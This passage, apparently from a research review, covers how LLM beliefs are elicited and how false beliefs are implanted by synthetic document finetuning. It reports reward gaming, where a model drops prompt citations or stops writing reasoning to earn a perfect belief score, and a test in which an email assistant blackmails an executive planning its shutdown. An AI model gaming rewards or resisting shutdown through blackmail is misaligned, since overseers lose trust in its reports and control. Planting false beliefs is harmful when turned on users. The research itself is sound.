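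Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on about 80% of the cases, including some that they used to decide when to stop fitting, and tested the predictions on the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the held-out answers. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves didn't improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the predictions also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder left a whole type of decision prompt or one of the three fields out of the fitting. Predictions for weaker models lost much more accuracy in that test.

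Few researchers can run 16 prompts per claim, but for the best models, the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together, measured as improvement over guessing. For example, if the other answers together rank 90% of pairs correctly, which is 40 points better than guessing, the stated probability alone would be at least 36 points better. For weak models it recovered much less.

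A model can rank cases well but still switch from "no" to "yes" at the wrong degree of belief. For each prompt, this switching point is the z for which logit(z) = −α/β. In weaker models, it depended on the description and was often higher for the bet. For example, a model might screen patients if it gives them at least a 33% chance of disease, but take the equivalent bet only from 50%. It would then screen a patient at 40% but refuse the bet, which looks incoherent even though both kinds of decision rank the patients in the same order. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

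The decision prompts always listed the affirmative option first, so α would include any preference for the first option. They also asked for reasoning before the answer, so the results provide little evidence of how the same models would answer without reasoning first.

Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, and then drew five stated probabilities from each piece. Across 30 cases in each field, about half of the variation in the answers to a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The trained model and the facts of the case therefore only partly determine the belief, which also depends on the reasoning in each run. A researcher who samples many answers after one piece of reasoning will precisely estimate that run's belief but may miss how much the runs differ.

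Two answers about the same patient could agree merely because both depend on the patient's age, not because they reflect a shared belief. Smolin and Wilder used the same design to help rule this out, asking all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case. The answers generally predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case. The facts of the case were identical, so they can't explain the extra agreement, but the shared text can. Part of what the two models "believed" may therefore have been in the written reasoning and not in the trained model.

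### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* applies a stricter test, checking whether the stated probability contains all the information the model has about the outcome. The study tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. In separate conversations, each model stated the probability of the condition and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

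Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having an illness, and 30 of them have it. The model also diagnoses the illness in 20 of the 100. If the 30% figure reflects all the model's information on the patients, about 6 of those 20 should be ill. If 15 are, the model must have used information in its diagnoses that the 30% figure doesn't reflect.

In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions carried such extra information. Knowing the true diagnosis improved predictions of the decision by less than 1% in four combinations, and by 23% for DeepSeek R1 on fever. The decisions mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. GPT-5 with high reasoning showed no significant reversal on any task, but for Llama 4 Scout on diabetes, half of the comparisons between diagnosing and ruling out moved in the wrong direction.

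This result is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that one stated probability carries most of the information. Even repeating an identical prompt changed the stated probabilities by about 0.10. If a model's belief is steady at 40% and it happens to state 30%, its decision will still follow the 40% and will contain information that the stated number lacks. A model with a single belief that it reports noisily would therefore fail the clinical test too. The test does rule out treating one stated number as the belief itself. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check with z inferred from all 16 answers, which gave z an advantage because those answers included the decision being tested. For highly capable models, the leftover dependence was small, averaging below 5% in relative terms.

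Wording can matter much more for decisions alone. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked ten models whether an AI agent should go ahead with an action, such as deleting a file, or check with the user. The models judged 48 scenarios in five equivalent formats, including a menu of options, the same menu in a different order and an open question. The share of "go ahead" answers changed by at most 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 but by 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. Models that gave the same answer on repeated trials tended to change less between formats.

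Pochampally then had the models carry out the tasks with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often than it had when judging a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The tool version didn't show the proposed action, so the two questions weren't quite the same. The decisions were also about permission, not facts. Still, a researcher who asks a model what oven temperature it would choose can't assume it will choose the same one when it controls the oven.

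### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a tendency called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for it with questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. In a neutral version, for example, the models had to say whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Other versions were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

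The wording had a large effect in English. GPT-4o chose the second option, such as "void", for 37% of the neutral questions, but gave the equivalent answer, "no", to 63% of the plain yes/no questions. All five models gave the negative answer more often when the question was yes/no. Option order may explain some of the change, because the neutral version always named the same option first. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

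Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whatever it means. The counts for the "disagree" version don't support this well. Braun compared the number of "no" answers there with the number of second-option answers to the neutral questions, but "no, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first option. A consistent GPT-4o would have said "no" 2,129 times out of 3,394, and it did so only 1,476 times. Adding the "yes" rates for opposite wordings gives a fairer test, since they should total 100% without a response bias. These are the rates from Braun's English counts, rounded:

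| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

By this measure, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leans either way. The "disagree" questions may be harder to read, in which case the sums reflect misreadings as well as a preference for one answer. The experiment is good evidence that the wording changes the answers, but weak evidence that models generally prefer "no".

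A larger experiment suggests that there is no general preference. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 short inferences. In one of them, the model reads that a certain guest must be at a party, and then has to say whether it is true that this guest will probably be there. The correct answer is "yes", and it becomes "no" if the question begins "Is it false that". They measured bias as

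bias = accuracy when "yes" is correct − accuracy when "no" is correct,

which is +1 for a model that always says "yes" and −1 for one that always says "no". Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". Even within one family the direction varied: the bias was +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B, −0.57 for the 4B version, +0.28 for the 8B version and −0.39 for the 14B version. Among the stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a bias of +0.10 and Claude Opus 4.7 one of −0.25. A correction for response bias therefore has to come from the model under study and not from a related one.

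Hasan and colleagues also report the lower of the two accuracies for each model, which favoring one answer can't inflate. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5, the level of a coin flip. The researchers wanted immediate answers, so they turned reasoning off or down wherever possible. The models may well do better when they reason first.

Some apparent bias comes from ambiguous questions. When Hasan and colleagues replaced "Is it incorrect that" with "Is it not correct that", Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from saying "yes" 24% of the time to 85%. English speakers often use the second form to invite agreement, so a "yes" may well mean "yes, it is correct", but the answer key counted it as "yes, it is not correct". Balancing a test by adding "not" to half of the questions risks introducing this error.

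Hasan and colleagues trace the general problem to earlier work, from 2021, that read answers from token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues gave a model an input without content to see which labels it favoured, then divided that preference out. In the same year, Holtzman and colleagues found that a model's probability can split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "450°F" and "450 degrees", so a researcher who reads only one wording will underestimate the answer's probability.

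Free-text questions don't make a model choose between "yes" and "no", but their wording can still influence the answer. *Templated or fully Synthetic?* (2026) measured models' political stances with two sets of open-ended prompts. One set consisted of fixed templates filled in with topics and stances, and a language model wrote the other from real examples. The two sets gave systematically different estimates for the same model. The difference was clearest under neutral framing, where the templates exaggerated the model's leaning toward the inserted text.

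### Three ways to state confidence

A model's confidence in its own answer is a belief as well, and researchers have several ways to ask about it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used three of them with five Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions:

- a number from 0 to 100;
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea";
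- a choice between answering and passing, where a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 2 and a pass counted as 0.

If the number, the labels and the choice all reflect the same confidence, they should rank the questions in roughly the same order. Before the experiment, Ghosh and colleagues set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 for each pair, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means unrelated orders. They found correlations of 0.13 between the number and the labels, 0.25 between the labels and the choice, and −0.07 between the number and the choice.

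Part of the reason is that the numbers hardly varied. Of 15,000 answers, 13,121 were 90 or higher, so they gave little basis for ranking the questions. But the choices also contradicted the numbers. If p is the probability of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, so a model should answer whenever p is above two thirds. A model that is 90% confident should never pass, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more. Perhaps they failed to apply the scoring rule, as weaker models did with Smolin and Wilder's bets. That could explain why they passed too often, but on its own it wouldn't change the order of the questions.

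Ghosh and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question and measured how far they agreed. On 842 questions, agreement was a better sign of whether the model was right than stated confidence, which was taken from the labels and adjusted to match past accuracy. Agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032), meaning it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence nevertheless had the lower calibration error (0.037 against 0.070), a common measure that compares confidence with actual success. It behaved much like a forecaster who says "28%" every day in a town where it rains on 28% of days. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

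These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the 842 questions came from only 10 of the 30 combinations of model and task. The results can't be carried over to today's leading models. But they do show that a low calibration error is poor evidence that a model's stated confidence reflects a belief about the particular question.

Even similar question formats can give different results. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) compares two ways of asking a model for probabilities at the same moment in a game. The model either named its leading candidates and gave a single probability to everything else, or gave a probability for every remaining candidate. The paper concludes that, for the model it tested, replacing the short list with the complete one affected the results.

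### Answers that repeat but give way under pressure

An answer that a model gives 30 times out of 30 may still not be a firm belief. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 samples, then added misleading context. For example, the model had correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, and was then told that six other AI agents had answered "Jacob Palis". Across all the questions, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

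Xu and colleagues suspected that facts hold up better when the model also knows related facts. For each target fact they wrote about eight questions on its neighbours, such as other events in Viana's career, and calculated

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p is the share of correct answers to the target question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for its m neighbours. If the model always gets the target right and gets each neighbour right 90% of the time, the score is 0.9. One neighbour that it never gets right brings the score down to zero.

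The test of the score covered four models and used only facts that each model had answered correctly every time. Under milder pressure, with a single piece of misleading context from another agent, accuracy fell by 23% to 29% for the facts with the lowest scores and by 11% to 19% for those with the highest. The score therefore reveals differences in how well facts hold up under pressure that repeating the question misses, though even the best-connected facts were still vulnerable. Having the model reason before answering had mixed effects and sometimes made the losses larger. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced them in almost every case.

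A changed answer does not clearly show that the model lacked a belief. Six agents agreeing on an obscure fact is some evidence for it, so the model may have changed its mind, as a person reasonably might. It may also have kept its belief and gone along with the group. In one test, adding a single agent that gave the right answer clearly improved accuracy, which fits either explanation. The experiment provides stronger evidence about repetition. Thirty identical answers show that a prompt gives a reliable result, but not that the result will hold under another prompt.

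Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Do Words Reflect Beliefs?*, similarly tested the stability of political opinions by giving 12 models arguments for and against 19 statements about economic policy. Left-leaning models kept their original position in 58% to 95% of cases, depending on the model, and right-leaning ones in 68% to 89%. How firmly a model held its position depended on the topic. The paper labels the positions that changed as pretended, which goes too far, since changing position in response to a good argument isn't pretence. But the result is a good reason not to infer a general political outlook from one round of questions.

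### Beliefs a model may not state

Training may teach a model to deny some views when a researcher asks about them directly. Social scientists have the same problem with people, and one solution is the list experiment. Respondents see several statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. A random half also see one sensitive statement. If the average count is 2.0 for the short list and 2.4 for the long one, about 40% of respondents agree with the sensitive statement. This assumes that they count honestly and that seeing the sensitive statement doesn't change their view of the others.

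Chupilkin (2026) tried this in *Hidden Topics* with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The short list contained two true statements and two false ones, such as "Dolphins are mammals" and "The Earth is flat". The sensitive statements were that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". Each model answered each version 100 times, with the statements in random order.

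The counts rose for mass surveillance in all three models. For Claude and Gemini, they rose for the other three statements as well. But when asked direct yes/no questions, Claude endorsed none of the statements, while Gemini and GPT-5 endorsed only mass surveillance. On a scale from 0 to 100, Gemini and GPT-5 rated mass surveillance above 50, and all other ratings were 50 or below. GPT-5 thus gave largely the same answers in every mode, but Claude and Gemini didn't.

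Chupilkin interprets the difference as approval that the models suppress when asked directly. It could also come from different thresholds. "Can sometimes be justified" is a weak claim, and a model that leans mildly towards it might count it in a list, rate it 30 out of 100 and still answer "no" when it has to choose. In Smolin and Wilder's terms, the modes would share a z but have different values of α, and the models would not be suppressing anything.

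A control condition added "The Sun rises in the West" and left the counts unchanged, so a longer list doesn't raise the count by itself. But this statement is plainly false, so a model can easily exclude it. A harmless but debatable statement, such as "Homework can sometimes be harmful", would be a better control. If adding it raised the average count by more than the rate of direct "yes" answers, the difference would come from the format, not concealment. The method could also test factual beliefs, and it would be most useful where researchers suspect that training has taught a model to deny something it still acts on.

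### One noisy belief or none

If a model has one belief about each case and the elicitation mode only shifts that belief or adds noise to it, changing the mode should affect how often the model answers "yes" but mostly preserve its ranking of the cases. If there is no shared belief, the ranking should change substantially too. A single belief rate can't distinguish these possibilities because it contains no information about the ranking.

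When capable models make decisions under uncertainty, they rank cases in the same order however the question is put. Smolin and Wilder found this in medical screening, a game of hidden roles and forecasts of experiments. The best reading of the evidence for these models and tasks is that each model has one belief, which its answers and decisions reflect imperfectly. The decisions of GPT-5 with high reasoning in the clinical study also fit this explanation. The small Qwen2.5 models are the clearest counterexample, since their three statements of confidence rank questions in nearly unrelated orders. Many models fall between these extremes. In Smolin and Wilder's weaker models, decisions still rose with the inferred belief, but only loosely.

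A mode can also fail without providing any evidence about the belief. Qwen3 0.6B said "yes" to at least 97% of the questions without a negation, whether or not the inference was valid. These answers can't show whether the model has a belief, so finding out would require other modes.

The favourable evidence comes from tasks that differ from most studies of factual belief. Smolin and Wilder's models read the relevant facts in the prompt and reasoned about them, while a model that answers a question about cakes has to recall what it learned in training. Their patients also ranged from very low to high risk, and with a range that wide, answers to even a crude question will rank most patients correctly. Of the experiments described here, those by Xu and colleagues and by Ghosh and colleagues tested recalled facts most directly, but neither used a leading model, so it is much less certain how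 well the modes agree about recalled facts in the strongest models.

A researcher who is interested in one claim can still test for a shared order by adding other claims, some clearly true, some clearly false and some uncertain. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) uses a procedure that would suit this. It shows the model two claims at a time and asks which is more likely, with nine versions of the question and both orders of presentation. It then gives each claim a strength s, chosen so that

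P(model picks claim j over claim k) = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_j) + exp(s_k))

matches the model's choices as closely as possible. Showing each pair in both orders cancels a preference for option A, and pooling the nine versions averages out the quirks of any one wording. But the formula will produce a ranking even if the nine versions disagree completely, so the researcher should also fit each version separately and report how well the rankings match.

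## Experiments with beliefs that were deliberately implanted

When a model's stated probability and its decisions disagree, researchers usually have no independent way to tell which is closer to its belief. Implanting a belief gives them a partial check. They choose a claim that the model rejects, train the model to accept it, and run the same test before and after training. A good test should give a low score for belief in the claim before training and a high score after.

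The check is only partial because researchers know what the training documents claimed but not what the model learned from them. If the score stays low, either the training failed to create the belief or the test failed to detect it. If the score rises, the model may believe the claim, or it may only have learned to talk as if it did. To distinguish belief from learned talk, researchers have to test models that endorse the claim for some reason other than belief.

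### Synthetic documents and four tests

A common way to implant a belief is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which means training a model on generated documents that treat the claim as true. Slocum and colleagues gave a language model a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim holds. The model turned this into news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and similar texts, then checked and revised them. The researchers trained the target model to predict the text of these documents, much as in pretraining. They used 40,000 documents for each claim, each about 500 tokens long, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages to make the model less likely to bring up the claim unprompted.

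These documents aren't conversations with a user, so if the trained model later tells someone to bake a cake at 450°F, it is applying what it learned in a new setting rather than repeating an answer from its training.

Early work on SDF measured belief with four tests:

| Test | Version for the cake claim |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice without the true answer | "How hot should the oven be for a cake: 250°F, 300°F, 400°F or 450°F?" |
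| Multiple choice with the true answer | "How hot should the oven be for a cake: 350°F or 450°F?" |
| Open question | "What oven temperature do professional bakers recommend for cakes?" A judge labels the answer. |
| Comparison of two accounts | The model reads a description of the 350°F world and one of the 450°F world, then reasons about which is real. |

The first test is the weakest, because a model that rejects the claim has no right answer to choose. If it guessed, it would pick the false claim a quarter of the time. In the early experiments, untrained models picked it about half the time even when the claim was absurd, perhaps because the wording of the questions suggested the expected answer. A model can therefore score 50% on this test without believing the claim.

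The comparison of two accounts is the hardest of the four tests to pass, because the model sees the true version and has to argue for the false one. Slocum and colleagues found that open questions and two-option choices gave similar results, but belief in the most absurd claims was much weaker when the model compared full accounts.

### A model that only pretends

An independent replication found that all four tests can give a perfect score to a model that has only been told to pretend a claim is true. It used Llama 3.3 70B and the false claim that honey spoils quickly because it contains so much sugar. After three rounds of training on 10,000 documents, the model scored roughly 50% to 80%. Without this training, it scored 100% on every test when its system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) told it to pretend that the claim was true.

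That model clearly had not come to believe that honey spoils quickly, and the instruction described the claim as false. The model's perfect scores are therefore false positives, and the "pretend" condition works as a control for any test of belief. A test that labels every pretending model as a believer has a specificity of 0% on those models, so researchers can't use its score to tell belief from pretence.

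A test of belief can fail on a model instructed to give misleading answers and still be useful on ordinary models, which mostly answer direct questions according to what they believe. The failure matters much more when researchers use the test to develop methods of implanting beliefs. Thousands of documents that repeat an absurd claim might teach a model to play along with it, and researchers who keep adjusting their method until the scores go up would not notice.

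The replication then tried to distinguish belief from pretence by making pretence harmful. Developers train models to avoid hurting people, so a model that is only pretending to believe a claim might stop when someone could get hurt, while one that believes it would have no such reason to stop. The new claim was that bleach is an effective sports drink, and the questions came from imaginary users who clearly planned to drink it undiluted. The trained model was supposed to recommend the bleach, and the pretending model was supposed to refuse.

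None of the versions scored high, including the trained one. The training may have failed, since that model also seems to have scored poorly on the open questions and the comparison of accounts. The test may also be one that no model could pass. Llama recommends real sports drinks, which suggests that it acts on its beliefs about drinks, but its training against harm might stop it from advising anyone to drink bleach, whatever it believes. Without a model known to believe the claim, it is unclear how to interpret a low score.

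A high score would also have been hard to interpret. In an informal trial, another model, DeepSeek R1, gave harmful answers in a scenario that the prompt labelled as fiction. Some models will evidently do harmful things as part of a role, so a harmful answer doesn't prove that a model believes the claim behind it.

### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues ran a much larger set of tests, with 24 claims grouped into four classes by plausibility. Two of the classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its original training data end.

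| Class | Number | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square. |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four. |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024. |

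The researchers compared SDF with two methods that need less compute. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and kept the one that worked best. For mechanistic editing, they used a program that changes specific weights to replace one association, such as the link between cakes and 350°F, with another.

Prompting and SDF gave similar results on questions that bear on the claims only indirectly. Both methods led the model to use most of the claims in practical tasks, reasoning about consequences and rough numerical estimates. For example, one claim was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When Slocum and colleagues asked the SDF model to improve a trading program, it built this effect into the code and cited the invented research behind it. The prompted model used the effect too. Models changed by mechanistic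 editing mostly failed to use the claims.

Prompted and SDF models did respond differently to pressure. The researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while SDF models usually kept it, except for some of the egregious claims. One SDF model, trained to believe that Kansas voters approved an abortion amendment in 2022 (they rejected it), defended the false result throughout the debate and invented more details to support it.

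None of the four methods used to make a model reason for longer consistently reduced its belief in implanted claims. The researchers tested six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and extended its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. The model switched between accepting and rejecting a claim during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not teach models to use extra reasoning to question what they already believe, so these results are limited evidence of conviction.

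Their results also show that direct questions alone can miss large differences in how widely a model applies a claim. In one experiment, they kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied their diversity, from paraphrases of a single description to texts written from many different prompts. More diverse documents hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but they greatly increased how often the model applied the claim elsewhere. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a related pattern for political views. Training a model on liberal or conservative conversations shifted its answers less as the questions moved further from the training topics, though it still affected a task that tests for gender bias.

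Indirect questions can also mislead, because training can make a claim more prominent without making it more credible to the model. After a basic version of SDF, models brought up the implanted topic in answers to distantly related questions much more often than the original model did. Slocum and colleagues told some of these models that they had recently learned something false, told others that they had recently learned something true, and asked them to guess what it was. The models named the implanted claim about equally often in both cases, so a mention doesn't show that the model treats the claim as true. The web pages and a special marker at the start of each document reduced these stray mentions but didn't eliminate them, so a judge that counts every mention as agreement will still overestimate belief somewhat.

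### Whether SDF teaches belief or pretence

Slocum and colleagues also ran the "pretend" control. As in the honey replication, the pretending model scored well on the open questions and the two-option choices. But when the researchers told the models to scrutinise their own reasoning, the pretending model's score fell sharply, while the SDF models' scores changed much less. In the honey replication, the pretending model still scored close to 100% after a similar warning. The claims differed between the two experiments, and perhaps the exact instructions did too, so researchers can't rely on this kind of warning to expose pretence.

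The result was clearer in their version of the harm test, where a wrong answer would have hurt someone. The model told to pretend endorsed the false claim much less often than the SDF model did, at least for subtle claims and for events before the cutoff. This is good evidence that SDF does more to a model than an instruction to pretend does. The evidence doesn't cover egregious claims, where the training was least successful and the suspicion of pretence is strongest.

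The comparison also has a gap. The control model pretends because of a sentence in its prompt, and it may quickly stop when the stakes rise. A model that learned to pretend from thousands of documents might be much less likely to stop, and could pass the same harm test.

A further experiment makes this less likely. The researchers trained models on conversations whose system prompt described the claim as false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt and asked ordinary questions, the models did not endorse the claim. The models had apparently learned to play a role, which they dropped when the prompt was removed. Adding a warning to each SDF document that its contents were false had a much smaller effect, and lowered belief only in the egregious claims.

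So pretence learned under an explicit instruction did not carry over to ordinary conversation, whereas the effects of SDF did. A model could still have learned to pretend in all circumstances, even without an instruction. But such a model would use the claim in its work, defend it in debate and act on it when people could be harmed, so it would differ little from a believer in the behavioural sense of belief.

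### Using a law and calling it false

The most revealing disagreement between tests came from the model that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false law of gravity. As described earlier, it solved physics problems with the law but identified it as an error in a text that it had to criticise. The false law was

F = Gm₁m₂/r³,

where the correct formula has r². Under the correct law, doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force to a quarter. Under the false one, it cuts the force to an eighth.

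The model uses the false law to solve physics problems but doesn't defend it when asked for criticism. A researcher would report a successful implant from the physics problems alone and a failed one from the requests for criticism alone. Reporting both results is more informative than averaging the scores, because the average would describe neither tendency.

Part of the difference may come from the wording of the request. In one version, the researchers told the model that the text came from another model with some false beliefs and asked it to identify precisely what was false, which implies that there is an error to find. The model trained on the Kansas claim, for instance, did not question the false election result but raised a confused doubt about whether the resulting abortion ban was still blocked. It seems to have looked for something to criticise because the question required it.

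Repeating the request with a correct text would help settle this. If the gravity model also called the inverse square law false when told that the text contained errors, its criticism of the inverse cube law would be weak evidence of what it believed. If it did not criticize the correct law, its criticism of the inverse cube law would show that it could still tell the two apart. This control serves the same purpose as balancing a test with questions whose correct answer is "no".

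In some cases, models were also better at finding the implanted falsehood when the researchers said the text came from another model than when they said it was the model's own.

Slocum and colleagues did include a matched control for another kind of pressure, simulated web search results. They gave the trained model a result with the true account, and its belief in the false claim fell substantially. For most classes of claim, the original model moved about as far toward the false claim when they gave it a result supporting that claim, even though it had started out knowing the truth. Models apparently give search results a lot of weight whatever they believed before, so changing an answer after reading one is poor evidence that the earlier belief was weak.

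Slocum and colleagues describe SDF as a partial success, which seems right for the behavioural evidence. They also studied the models' activations and found that the more plausible claims were harder to tell apart from genuine knowledge.

### Counting only answers that don't cite the prompt

SDF requires a separate round of training for each claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed in a special tag in its system prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, each preceded by the claim it was about in the tag, and tested it on claims it had not seen.

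The risk of pretence is especially clear here because the claim is in the prompt. An ordinary model may use the claim simply because it treats the prompt as an instruction. Sutradhar and Roger therefore used a stricter definition of belief rate, which counts an answer only if it acts on the claim and neither the answer nor the written reasoning before it cites the tag or the prompt as the source.

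In one example, the prompt contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When the researchers asked how old the company was, the trained model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this founding date, assumed that the year was 2023 and answered 28. This counts as belief, but the same answer would have counted as a failure if the model had attributed the date to the provided facts.

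By this definition, the original Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of 0.09 on simple questions. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which may have made them easier. Training on 4,000 claims gave a rate of about 0.6 on false claims from two public datasets, compared with about 0.76 on the study's own claims.

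The measured rate of belief depends heavily on whether answers that cite the prompt are counted. In a smaller experiment with 80 claims, the original model acted on the claim in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the claim in about 90% of its answers after training, but at most 20% of its answers did so without naming the source.

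The stricter rule filters out many answers that merely follow the prompt, but it can also reject real beliefs, since people often say where they learned something they firmly believe. Citing a source is especially reasonable for events after a model's knowledge cutoff, because the model has no other way to know about them. On claims about such events, the prompt-trained model fell short of ordinary SDF in every test, and some of that shortfall may be a difference in how openly the model cites its source. It is therefore safer to read the share of answers that act on the claim alongside the share that also present it as the model's own knowledge.

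### Training a model to score well

Sutradhar and Roger then trained some models directly on their measure of belief. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. A judge read each answer along with the reasoning before it. The reward was 1 if the model acted on the claim and never named the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise.

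This raised the belief rate, and the model matched ordinary SDF on some tests. But the researchers warn that the result is harder to trust, because the training could have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without changing how much it believed the claim.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers act on the claim without citing the prompt, 60 act on it and cite the prompt, and 20 reject it. The belief rate counts only the first group, so it is 20%. If training removes every citation but changes nothing else, the belief rate rises to 80%, although the share of answers that act on the claim was already 80%. Reporting that share alongside the belief rate would show that it had not changed.

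Some of their early attempts show how a model can earn the reward in unintended ways:

- One version of the reward gave some credit for answers that referred to the prompt indirectly. The share of answers that followed the claim reached 95%, but between 78% and 93% of those still cited the prompt on direct questions.
- Another version required at least 200 characters of reasoning. Nearly all of the shortest passing answers still contained little real reasoning, and 17% of the answers that earned the reward did not express genuine belief.
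- With faster training, the model almost stopped reasoning in writing. Its measured belief rate was a perfect 1.0.

The last case is a good reason to distrust a perfect score. A model that writes no reasoning has fewer chances to mention the prompt, so it passes more easily. Researchers also have less text to use in judging what it believes.

Tests that the reward didn't target are more informative. In one, a user twice told the model that it was wrong and reliable sources contradicted the claim. The original model still asserted the claim at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the model trained only on documents and 55% for the one also trained with reinforcement learning. On another test, with questions that took the true version for granted, reinforcement learning made the results slightly worse. Training directly on the belief measure thus added little to the robustness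 gained from the documents. Sutradhar and Roger also examined the models' activations because they could no longer rely on behaviour alone.

Researchers can optimise for a test without using it as a reward. Slocum and colleagues tried 20 system prompts and chose the one that scored best on the comparison of two accounts. They also developed their SDF method by repeatedly testing it on Llama 3 70B. By their measures, the implanted beliefs were strongest in that model, and some other models scored about 20 points lower on two of the tests. They note that Llama may be easier to change, or the method may have become adapted to it. Keeping at least one test, and preferably one model, out of development would help distinguish these explanations.

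The difference between belief and compliance matters for one of the main intended uses of these methods, convincing a model that a safety test is real. Sutradhar and Roger tried this with a simulated company in which an AI email assistant can blackmail the executive who plans to shut it down. Their trained version of Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed the executive in 13 of 120 runs without any added claim, and in 8 of 120 with a claim in the tag that the situation was real, which is no clear change. But even without the claim, the model described the scenario as a test in only 5 of 120 runs, so there was hardly any suspicion to remove. The experiment can't show whether the model believed the claim, and the researchers don't say that it did.

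### Answers left out of the count

A belief rate also depends on which answers the researchers exclude. On open questions, Slocum and colleagues discarded any answer that the judge found ambiguous. For events after the knowledge cutoff, the trained model also refused about 20% of the time and the original model about 50%, because the events were too recent for them to know about. The published scores cover only the remaining answers.

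Suppose 90% of the trained model's remaining answers expressed the false belief, compared with 40% of the original model's. These two rates are invented, but the refusal rates are real. The training would seem to have raised belief by 50 percentage points.

The trained model answered 80 of the 100 questions, and 72 of those answers (90%) expressed the belief. If it had also answered the other 20, its belief rate across all 100 could have been anywhere from 72% to 92%. The original model answered only 50 questions, and 20 of those answers expressed the belief, so its rate across all 100 could have been anywhere from 20% to 70%.

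| Assumption about the missing answers | Trained model | Original model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would have resembled the other answers | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| None would have expressed the belief | 72% | 20% | 52 points |
| All of the trained model's would have, none of the original's | 92% | 20% | 72 points |
| None of the trained model's would have, all of the original's | 72% | 70% | 2 points |

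The apparent gap of 50 points could therefore lie anywhere between 2 and 72 points. In general, if a model refuses a share r of the questions and expresses the belief in a share p of its answers, its full rate lies between

p(1 − r) and p(1 − r) + r.

This range is r wide, and the range for the difference between two models is as wide as the sum of their refusal rates, here 70 points. Asking more questions doesn't narrow either range, because the number of missing answers grows in proportion.

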